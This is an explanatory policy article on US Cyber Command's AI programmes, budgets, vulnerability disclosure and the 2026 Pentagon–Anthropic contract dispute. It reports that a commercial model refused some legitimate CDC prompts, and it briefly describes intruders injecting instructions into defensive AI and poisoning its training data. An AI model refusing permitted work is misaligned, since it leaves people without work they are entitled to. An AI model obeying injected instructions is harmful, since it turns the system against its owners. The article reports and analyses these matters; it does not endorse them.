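The first row is about attack. Target development means choosing which system to attack and learning enough about it to do so. The documents pair it with "mission dependency analysis", which traces what an enemy's operation relies on. An air defence battery, for instance, might depend on a power supply, a data link and a maintenance database, and the database may be much easier to reach than the radar. The command wants AI to shorten this work so that it can offer more options at any time. Published tests of frontier models mostly measure how well they break into networks,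 so they reveal little about how well a model would choose among such targets.

The other entries are defensive or could serve either side, but the number of entries doesn't show how much effort goes into each kind of work, and preparatory work is useful for attack as soon as someone orders one. Even so, "offensive AI task force" describes neither body well. The 2024 task force sits in a force with a defensive mission, and the 2026 one has a mandate to study safe use across all missions. Both are general AI task forces in organisations that conduct offensive operations. The same applies to the Army's Task Force Lexington, whose agents work on running and defending networks as well as attacking them.

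### Following the money

For fiscal 2026 Cyber Command requested $5 million to start a programme called Artificial Intelligence for Cyberspace Operations. According to MeriTalk, the sum came out of the command's own operations and maintenance budget, so it was not new money. The programme accounted for about half of one per cent of a larger research item, for which the command requested $903 million that year, according to *Cyber Operations Technology Support* on HigherGov, a database of government spending.

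The request for fiscal 2027 was $138 million, more than 27 times as much. Breaking Defense also gives the command's projections for the years after that:

| Fiscal year | AI for cyber operations |
|---|---|
| 2026 (requested) | $5 million |
| 2027 (requested) | $138 million |
| 2028 (projected) | $124 million |
| 2029 (projected) | $50 million |
| 2030 (projected) | $47 million |

The jump looks more sudden than it was because the annual AI line leaves out $250 million from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025. The law set the money aside for the "expansion of Cyber Command artificial intelligence lines of effort" (text in AGORA, a collection of AI laws). CyberScoop (2025) called it the law's largest single amount for cybersecurity. The command therefore had 50 times its $5 million available before fiscal 2026 began. Rudd was probably referring to this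 money when he thanked Congress for "a significant and strategic investment".

The projections suggest that the command will spend heavily to build the tools, then less to maintain them. Or it may expect other budget lines to cover the cost once the tools are in daily use. Pentagon projections several years ahead often change, so the later rows are less reliable than the first two.

The documents divide the $138 million into four purposes: intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; offensive operations; defensive operations; and "integrated foundational activities", such as testing models and training staff. They promise "measurable" improvement in each, but Breaking Defense gives no dollar amount for any of them, so any figure for the offensive share is a guess.

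In 2027, Cyber Command plans to copy its AI task forces across the whole organisation, provide large language models at several levels of classification, and add AI to the training of cyber personnel. Providing the models overlaps with the job of the 2026 task force, so there may soon be money to put that task force's findings into practice. If every part of the command has a task force with a budget and trained staff, the task forces will be ordinary units, even though their name suggests something temporary.

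The command also pays for most of its weapons outside the AI budget line. The same research item contains separate projects for "cyber weapons" and "hard targets", which cover exploits, implants (hidden programs that keep an intruder's access open) and payloads (the code that produces the effect). According to HigherGov, the aims include automating intelligence-driven operations. Another project produces an average of one new capability per quarter. Any of these projects could fund AI tools without having "AI" in its title.

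The July 2025 law also provides $1 billion over four years for offensive cyber operations, meant to strengthen the military's Indo-Pacific Command, according to TechRadar's *Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill" set to award $1 billion funding*. The money's specific uses are not stated and may or may not include AI, so the published AI budget line is best read as a lower limit on US spending on AI for hacking.

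Congress handles a request like the one for 2027 through an authorisation act, which sets policy and approves programmes, and separate appropriations acts, which provide the money. The House Armed Services Committee published its $1.15 trillion authorisation bill on 26 May 2026, and MeriTalk found that it mirrored the President's discretionary request. The committee approved the bill on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, but according to MeriTalk it still had to pass the full House and survive negotiations with the Senate. Because the bill follows the overall request, it probably leaves room for the $138 million. However, the vote covered the whole defence budget and provided no money, so it is weak evidence of what lawmakers thought of this item.

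### What the task force has produced since May

Neither Cyber Command nor the NSA has published any results from the 2026 task force. This is unsurprising, because a group that studies how to run models on top-secret networks will write its findings on those networks, and a good result might be only a rule about which files a model may read.

The closest public evidence of task force activity concerns the NSA. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that senior NSA officials considered Mythos very important for finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems, and that tests were under way to see how well the model could hack into highly protected foreign networks. Such work would fall under the task force's reported mandate, and the timing fits. However, other parts of the agency could have run the tests, since the NSA had access to Mythos before the email became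 public and the newspaper did not link the tests to the task force.

The NSA's reorganisation includes a new centre for AI, which may take over some of the task force's work or draw on the same experts.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would join the 11 existing combatant commands. He cited "cheap compute, superintelligence, and advanced commercial manufacturing" as forces that have changed war, and a four-star officer would lead the command, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The command's name and the existing use of AI agents in cyber operations raise the question of whether it will take over some of those operations.

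The approved mission of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command does not mention cyber operations. Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, described the mission in a 30 November memo to senior officials, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which in practice means drones in the air, on land and at sea. These capabilities do not include AI agents that move through computer networks, since such agents are not unmanned vehicles.

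Cyber Command and the new Autonomous Warfare Command could still compete for staff. *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan, 2026) summarises a founding memo under which the new headquarters is to have its own staff, budget and purchasing powers, and dedicated careers for officers and enlisted troops. Some of the people it wants will have software skills, and Cyber Command is trying to keep such people through its own reforms. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also have to set up a component of the new command. Those components will have to draw their staff from elsewhere.

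The boundary could also blur on the battlefield. Ryan, a retired Australian general, expects the new command to bring together drones' communications links and the software that analyses their data. Cyber teams will probably have to defend those networks. If an American unit hacks the control system of an enemy's drones, it will be attacking an unmanned vehicle through a computer network, and the published mission does not make clear which command should order the attack.

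Project Agincourt also shows how much longer it takes to set up a permanent command than a task force. Its leaders have a year, until 1 October 2027, to reach what the Pentagon calls initial operational capability. They had until the end of December 2026 to confer with Congress about the command's powers and until 7 January to send the President a nominee to lead it. Creating a unified combatant command also requires a law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would permit a "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command". If Congress does not act in time, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the November memo. The new command would then begin by order, much as a task force does.

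## How offensive and defensive missions share the same AI

Cyber Command funds offensive and defensive AI from one budget line, and in many cases it will be buying the same model for both. A model that searches for flaws reads a program's code, finds a place where the program might mishandle its input, and runs the program to check. If the program crashes or leaks data it should protect, the model has found a vulnerability. Defenders and attackers do the same work up to this point, but then the defender writes a patch to remove the flaw, while the attacker writes an exploit to take advantage of it.

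Defenders often want a working exploit too, because a software maintainer with hundreds of reports to read will start with flaws that someone has shown can be exploited. Writing a sophisticated exploit can take a person days or weeks. Researchers have got older AI models to produce one in hours, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

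Once a flaw is found, the remaining work is harder for the defender. An attacker needs only one target that still has the flaw, while the defender has to write a fix that breaks nothing else and get every user to install it. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns of a transition period in which attackers may move faster than defenders' existing procedures can handle. Defenders already seem short of capacity for repairs. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reported in May that the US government had moved 29,000 backlogged entries in its public database of known flaws to a category called "Not Scheduled".

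### What defenders do with the models

Project Glasswing is the best-known attempt to use AI flaw-finding for defence. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public but let a consortium of organisations use it to find and fix flaws before others had comparable tools. Anthropic reports that Mythos has found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The fixes protect users only once they are installed, and the head start may be short. According to CSIS, most assessments are that China already has similar models or will have them in slightly less than a year.

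The Army wants Project Griffin to provide AI agents that read the feeds from its many network sensors and respond to intruders as they act, faster than a person could. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes the August 2026 solicitation for the central component, which the Army calls the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node. Its agents could give seven kinds of command, from placing a temporary firewall block to patching a vulnerability.

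Administrators would set "confidence thresholds" for these commands, so the system might block a suspicious connection on its own when its confidence is very high and only raise an alert when its confidence is lower. They would also get a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds, a record of everything the agents did, and an "undo" function. Undo makes sense here because the Army controls both ends of the action, so if an agent blocks a legitimate user by mistake, someone can let the user back in. For now the agents are to work with a human operator, though Pugh, the Army's cyber adviser, said they might act autonomously in the future.

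Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, worried that the agents could become targets and leave the Army more exposed, DefenseScoop reported. CSIS lists two such attacks that have already happened elsewhere. Intruders have slipped instructions to a defensive AI system that make it hand over information or work against its owner, and have altered its training data so that it gives wrong answers.

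Griffin is a small programme. In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, an IT contractor, from more than 100 submissions for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total, Harper (2026) reported in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*. Cyber Command's AI request for 2027 is more than 50 times as large. In his statement on the choice, Pugh promised tools "to detect, divert and deceive threat actors", a phrase from the White House's March 2026 cyber strategy, and described agents for "network defense and disruption". Griffin is defensive, but the same language would fit an offensive programme nearly as well.

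According to ExecutiveGov, Air Forces Cyber's broader plan has four priorities. The command will monitor and harden its networks around the clock, concentrate protection on the most critical ones, hamper intruders who are already inside, and adopt newer security designs such as network segmentation. Segmentation divides a network into compartments so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the rest. It helps even against flaws that no defender knows about.

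Griffin and the Air Forces Cyber plan take little from the offensive teams except staff and money. Glasswing is different because a patch closes a flaw to every attacker, including American ones. If the NSA finds a flaw in a router that both American hospitals and the Chinese army use, it can have the flaw fixed or use it to get into the Chinese army's network, but it can't reliably do both.

### Disclosing a flaw or keeping it

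The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have at stake. The current charter, which the White House published in November 2017, covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. An agency that learns of one reports it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosing or keeping it. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to respond. If the agencies disagree and can't settle the matter themselves, it goes to the Equities Review Board.

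The board has members from the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, the Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Office of Management and Budget. Its Defense Department members include people from the NSA and Cyber Command. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't, and an agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to the National Security Council. Once the government decides to disclose a flaw, it aims to tell the software's maker within seven business days. If the government keeps a flaw secret, the board reviews the decision every year.

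The charter groups its criteria under four headings. For the router, the defensive criteria are how many American networks use it, how much harm an intruder could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The operational criteria are how useful the flaw is against important targets and whether there is another way in. The board also considers the government's relations with companies, which may be angry to learn that officials knew about the flaw, and with foreign governments. The charter assigns no weights to these criteria, so two boards could reach different decisions about the same router.

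Agreements with private companies or foreign partners can restrict what the government may disclose, so an agency that buys an exploit from a broker under a confidentiality agreement may not be free to report the underlying flaw.

There is little public evidence that the process still works as the charter prescribes. An official report for fiscal 2023, made public in early 2025, stated that the government had disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had reviewed in earlier years. The report did not include how many flaws the government kept secret, so readers cannot calculate the share it disclosed. It is unclear how regularly the board meets in 2026.

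Thirty-nine is small beside the thousands of flaws that Anthropic says one model found. A Glasswing member can fix a flaw in its own product without going through the government's process, but any new flaws that the NSA finds in its own tests of Mythos should go through it. The process relies on debate among ten government bodies and probably couldn't handle a thousand submissions a month. The government would then have to hire many more reviewers, set default rules for whole classes of flaws, or let a backlog grow. Flaws in a backlog stay secret by default, which suits the offensive teams.

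### How long a secret flaw stays secret

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how soon someone else will find it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 zero-days from a private group of exploit writers. They estimated that outsiders discover and publicly disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile each year. If that rate is constant, the share still secret after t years is 0.943ᵗ, or about 89% after two years.

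*Taking Stock*, published the same year by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, found a higher rate. Of more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in widely used products such as web browsers and Android phones, 15 to 20% were independently discovered by at least two parties within a year. More collisions are to be expected in these products because many people search them for flaws, often for rewards. The table also includes an assumed rate of 50%.

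| Share rediscovered each year | Still secret after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's estimate) | 94% | 89% | 75% |
| 20% (upper figure from Herr and colleagues) | 80% | 64% | 33% |
| 50% (assumed) | 50% | 25% | 3% |

To maintain a stock of 100 secret flaws, a command has to replace about six a year at RAND's rate and 50 a year at a 50% rate. The chance that someone else finds a given flaw within two years also rises from 11% to 75%, and the finder may be a criminal or a foreign spy who uses it against Americans. Under the charter's criteria, this makes the argument for disclosure much stronger.

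No newer study seems to have measured the rate since models began finding flaws in bulk, but indirect evidence suggests it has risen. According to IAPS, an AI model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and through most of 2025 people reported such finds in single or double digits. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500. The search is also spreading beyond companies that can control who uses their models. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, to find new flaws in software that people use.

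Hidden flaws probably don't become known at a constant rate. When a strong new model comes out, many people will point it at the same popular software within weeks, and a large share of the flaws may become known at once. The flaws the model couldn't find may stay hidden for years, until a better model appears. A flaw that a command found with a commercial model is therefore a poor one to keep secret, since every other customer of that model can find it the same way. A flaw that took human experts months to find, or that sits in military equipment no outsider can examine, will stay hidden longer. Fewer Americans are exposed to a flaw in foreign military equipment, so there is also less reason to disclose it.

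AI also makes flaws easier to replace, so a command might keep each flaw for less time and find new ones more often. This would work for quick operations but less well for the long, hidden access that a command wants in case of war. Even then, an intruder already inside can sometimes stay after the original flaw is fixed. If flaws are fixed quickly, commanders may also feel pressure to use them early, which could make a crisis more dangerous.

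A secret flaw can also leak. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools, including one that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency had reportedly used for more than five years. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch that March, but two months later the WannaCry malware used the flaw to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The attackers got the flaw from the leak rather than by rediscovering it, and computers without the patch were still vulnerable.

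### The argument for joining the two missions

Since 2018 American policy has leaned towards joining offence and defence. Cyber Command's guiding idea, persistent engagement, is that its teams should stay in constant contact with adversaries and disrupt them even in peacetime, instead of waiting for a large attack. The Pentagon's related phrase, "defend forward", means confronting threats close to their source. AI agents suit this approach because constant contact takes a lot of staff. It also takes a steady supply of ways into foreign networks, which increases demand for undisclosed software flaws.

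The argument starts from the claim, probably its strongest, that defence needs access to the attacker's networks. A team inside a hacking group's servers may see a new tool before the group uses it, and can then warn the targets or break the tool. But seeing the tool is espionage, and the NSA can do that and pass its findings to defenders without anyone launching an attack. Such access also works best against groups that American intelligence already watches. Small gangs that run cheap agents with a downloaded model give it much less to watch.

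Supporters also point out that both missions need the same skills. A person who can break into a foreign router can find the weak points in an American one, and the United States has too few such people to staff two separate organisations well. AI may weaken this argument, because there is less reason to pool the experts if models supply more of the skill. But the models themselves, installed on classified machines beside secret data, may then become the scarce resource. Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* quotes Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, as wanting access to "all the models". Paying for that separately for each mission would be wasteful.

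The remaining premise is speed. When an intrusion takes only a few hours, a defender who has to ask another headquarters for help may get it too late. This is a good reason to plan jointly for responses that must take place in a foreign network. However, the most urgent steps usually take place on the defender's own network. A Griffin agent can block a connection on an Army network without an offensive team.

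The premises make a good case for sharing models, training and intelligence. The case for putting both missions under one commander is weaker, because separate organisations can share all three by agreement, if more slowly. *Understanding and countering cyber threats*, from Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, calls offence versus defence "a false binary" and recommends a more holistic approach. CSIS's *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity* goes further, arguing from a series of wargames that the government must build both offence and defence into its national security strategy. The players had no shared idea of what counted as an act of war or a proportional response in cyberspace, but a single headquarters could be just as confused about proportionality as two.

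### One general for both

Defenders of the dual-hat arrangement say that one officer can quickly settle the recurring conflict between spies who want to keep listening on a network and a military team that wants to disrupt it. The arrangement also simplifies orders that concern both bodies. In September 2026, after Hegseth told Cyber Command and several intelligence agencies to protect the midterm elections from foreign interference, Rudd could promise cooperation on behalf of both organisations he leads, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth Issues Memo to Counter Foreign Threats to Elections*.

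Critics answer that defence will tend to lose conflicts with offence because it has no chief of its own. The officer who would benefit from an unpatched flaw also runs the agency that manages the disclosure process and protects the government's most sensitive systems. In December 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended that different people lead the NSA and Cyber Command. It also recommended that the NSA's defensive branch become a separate agency and that the government get zero-days patched quickly, with rare and brief exceptions. Obama kept one person in charge of both organisations, and in 2016 the NSA merged its defensive branch with its intelligence collectors.

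The defence act for fiscal 2017 bars ending the shared leadership of Cyber Command and the NSA until the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff certify that doing so won't put Cyber Command's effectiveness at unacceptable risk. A study group led by Joseph Dunford, a former chairman, recommended in 2022 that the arrangement continue. A Cyber Command with its own frontier models and its own budget depends less on the NSA's experts and tools, so a split would harm it less than it would have in 2016. But a split would break up the joint task force's work on running models on top-secret networks.

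The critics' case would be stronger if they could point to particular flaws that the NSA kept secret for Cyber Command's sake and that later hurt Americans. The flaw WannaCry exploited comes closest, but the NSA's own intelligence collectors would have wanted to keep it no matter who ran Cyber Command, so a separate commander would remove only part of the conflict.

Any joint arrangement also risks losing the software industry's trust. Government defenders need companies to report intrusions and share code, but a company will hesitate if it suspects the information may reach an attack team. After WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly criticised governments for stockpiling software flaws and called on them to report flaws to vendors. The NSA has tried to repair relations, for example by reporting a serious Windows 10 flaw to Microsoft in January 2020 and taking public credit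 for it.

Trust matters more when the defence depends on AI companies. Anthropic could run Glasswing because software makers believed it would tell them about flaws first. If they knew the NSA was searching the same products with the same model and keeping some of the flaws it found secret, they would still want Anthropic's private reports but might share less with the government. According to Defense One, Washington has also begun to let vetted US companies conduct government-approved operations against foreign cybercriminals, so foreign customers may wonder which American security firms also carry out attacks.

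### The Pentagon's case for offence

Paul Lyons, Sutton's deputy, argues for offence more bluntly than most officials. His job includes setting the department's cyber policy and overseeing how it carries out its strategy, according to the Department of War's *Dr. Paul J. Lyons*. He expects frontier models to "fundamentally change warfare as we know it", CyberScoop reported. He has argued that the United States has been largely defensive in cyberspace, that this is a losing approach, and that the country has to dominate the full range of cyber operations. He cited the January 2026 operation that removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, as an example, saying cyber operations lowered the risk to the mission and the troops.

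Venezuela is evidence that hacking can help a raid, but it has little bearing on whether offence protects American water companies or hospitals. Lyons's criticism of a defensive posture depends on offence providing that protection. The posture was also less defensive than the criticism implies, since persistent engagement had been policy since 2018.

The White House strategy also covers both offense and defense. *Trump Cyber Strategy Outlines Offensive Posture, Federal Network Security Push* (Smith, 2026) lists its six pillars. The first is shaping adversaries' behaviour with both offensive and defensive operations, and others cover federal networks and critical infrastructure. An industry document written before the strategy's release described the goal of the offensive part as "preemptive erosion" of adversaries' ability to hack, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock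 cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025).

Critics reply that the government is neglecting defence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* calls the offence-first approach "a dangerous miscalculation" that will not reduce Beijing's campaigns and comes during a serious decline in American defences. Its companion piece, *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short*, points to vacant leadership posts, budget cuts and staff turnover at the agencies that have to carry out the strategy. The Atlantic Council's *Victory reimagined* raised a similar concern in 2022, calling defend forward a necessary shift in thinking but warning that defeating adversaries should not displace securing networks.

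The critics have the better argument on China. A government with many hacking teams can replace a server or tool that Americans destroy, and AI makes replacing it cheaper. A repaired flaw in an American network stays repaired whichever team attacks next. Offence probably works better against a smaller group that depends on a few people and machines. This doesn't require the Pentagon to give up offence, but it suggests that the next dollar spent on AI would often do more good in patching.

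The Pentagon's cyber strategy, its first since 2023, was due to settle some of these priorities. Sutton told Congress in April that it was coming, and officials first promised it for the summer. In September, Defense One's sources expected it within days. By early December there was no public sign of its release, so its contents are known only from previews.

Sutton gave Congress three priorities: building cyber operations into every domain of warfare, gaining an advantage over adversaries, and reorganising the cyber forces. Under the first, planners would consider using a cyber tool to disrupt an enemy's communications alongside an airstrike, as officials say they did in Venezuela and Iran. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that at a conference in June, Sutton promised "a very clear and specific vision" for AI in the cyber force and a new operational partnership with industry. A job advertisement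 by the contractor Parsons mentions an action plan with about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort but does not describe them. None of these previews explains how the department would decide whether to patch or keep the flaws its models find.

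## Who decides how a military may use a commercial AI model

The NSA needs a model that can find a flaw before it can patch the flaw or keep it secret, and private companies own the best models. A cyber command needs access to such a model, a version that will do the work, and a contract that permits it. The company can refuse any of these. In 2026 the Pentagon banned one of its most capable suppliers over a disagreement about contract terms.

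### Access

Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before a Pentagon security agency cleared it to support top-secret projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the military began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Until early 2026 Claude was the only AI model allowed on the Pentagon's classified network, the Washington Examiner reported.

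A company may also keep its strongest model from most customers. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026, the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute got access. According to Axios, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, did not get access. OpenAI used the confusion to promote a competing product, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to federal, state and foreign governments.

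Governments also restrict access to models. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign citizens from using Mythos, including some of the engineers who had built it, and lifted the ban two weeks later without explanation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, classed models like Mythos as "cyber weapons" and said their makers had to be careful with them. Michael wants companies to control what the public can do with these models and to leave military uses to the government.

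### Why public models refuse

A company that sells a model to the public often can't tell who is using it. A request for a working exploit looks much the same whether it comes from a hospital's security team or a gang that wants to rob the hospital. Companies therefore train public models to decline many such requests. Anthropic also runs software that looks for harmful activity on commercial Claude and sometimes intervenes.

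These safeguards also stop some legitimate users. In 2025, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of their prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its contractors to fix this.

With a restricted version of a model, the company vets the customer and then relaxes the checks on individual requests. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon's work was also looser than the commercial one, and as of January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

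The main advantage of a restricted version is that it refuses less than the public one. It doesn't necessarily have more hacking knowledge. Refusals were one reason some models did badly in Booz Allen's tests. But a contract can't remove every refusal, because some come from training. To change a Claude model's trained behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one, because it can't patch the model like ordinary software. An operator who meets an unexpected refusal during a mission would need another model or another way to do the job.

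### The two restrictions

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Senior officials told The New York Times, whose article The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, that Anthropic had presented 25 pages of restrictions. Over several months the company gave up all but two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without ultimate human control.

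Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the reasons in emails to Michael. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove the first objection, but they would not remove the second, which is partly about a gap in the law.

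The Pentagon held that the government decides how to use its tools within the law. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's AI contracts. He also pointed out that Raytheon, which makes missiles, doesn't dictate how the military uses them. Michael objected that a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. He said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception.

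The missile comparison is only partly convincing. A company that trains a model may know about failures that a military user can't easily foresee, but this is a stronger reason for the company to warn the customer than for it to have the final word.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to a Fox News story carried by the radio station WFMD. If so, Anthropic's restrictions would have limited the military little at the time, and the dispute was mainly over who had the authority to set them. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, defends the Pentagon on this point. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn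 down its business, but objects to a "mission-critical" supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

The mistrust grew worse when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Maduro in Venezuela. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to how the military had used its tools.

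On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, having repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

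### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March.

| | First law | Second law |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
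| Ruling | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November | The court has permanently barred the government from enforcing it | In force, while Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's case rested on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. According to the evidence, however, the company can't access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

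Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In his view, the company could still create a risk without touching a running model, because it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the military can't keep using an old version forever. The majority also considered the CDC refusals and the Pentagon's fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

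The two statutes explain much of the difference between the rulings, but the judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Katsas thought the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, while Lin thought it acted because of the company's public criticism. Michael's memo supports both readings. It says the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

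Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, and Anthropic had never claimed a right to the contract. Other AI companies have more at stake in whether the government may also treat a supplier's limits as a security risk and make its contractors drop the supplier. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling could extend the law to American companies whose restrictions conflict with military needs. Any AI company that now asks the Pentagon for limits therefore has less bargaining power.

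Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not ruled by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

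Michael told CNBC on the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to the website Freedom Bunker's account of the interview, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development, a broader prohibition than the two restrictions in the court record. He may have been thinking of the stricter commercial terms, which would matter to weapons makers that buy Claude for themselves.

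### The NSA's use of Mythos

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but it could still use Anthropic's products after the ban. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes "panic" inside the administration in April, when the Pentagon realised it had just barred itself from what might be the most powerful new cyberweapon available. A senior official who had recently left the government said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

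Officials said the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis, although the Pentagon did not allow Claude to be used for intelligence analysis or writing code. The NSA was looking for weak points in foreign networks, including those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. It isn't clear how the officials distinguish an experiment from an operation. The NSA can learn how good the model is by running it against a laboratory copy of a foreign network, but if it uses Mythos to get into the real network, it also gains access that it can use for spying or an attack.

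About six Anthropic engineers were to work at the NSA to help it use Mythos for intelligence, according to Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026), which summarises a newspaper report based on anonymous sources. It was unconfirmed whether Mythos was part of offensive missions. This would be a closer relationship than the one in the court record, where Anthropic hands over a model, responds to the Pentagon's feedback and can't see the Pentagon's prompts. The arrangement would give the Pentagon expert help, but also make it more dependent on staff from a company it calls a security risk.

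In a May interview, Michael described Mythos as "a separate national security moment" because of its ability to find and patch flaws. This is a good argument for using the model on American networks, but not for testing it against foreign ones. Judge Lin also cited the government's talks with Anthropic about Mythos as evidence that officials did not really believe the company might sabotage its own software. The government offered no evidence to explain the talks. A defender of the Pentagon could reply that having a few experts run one model under close supervision is safer than using it across the whole military.

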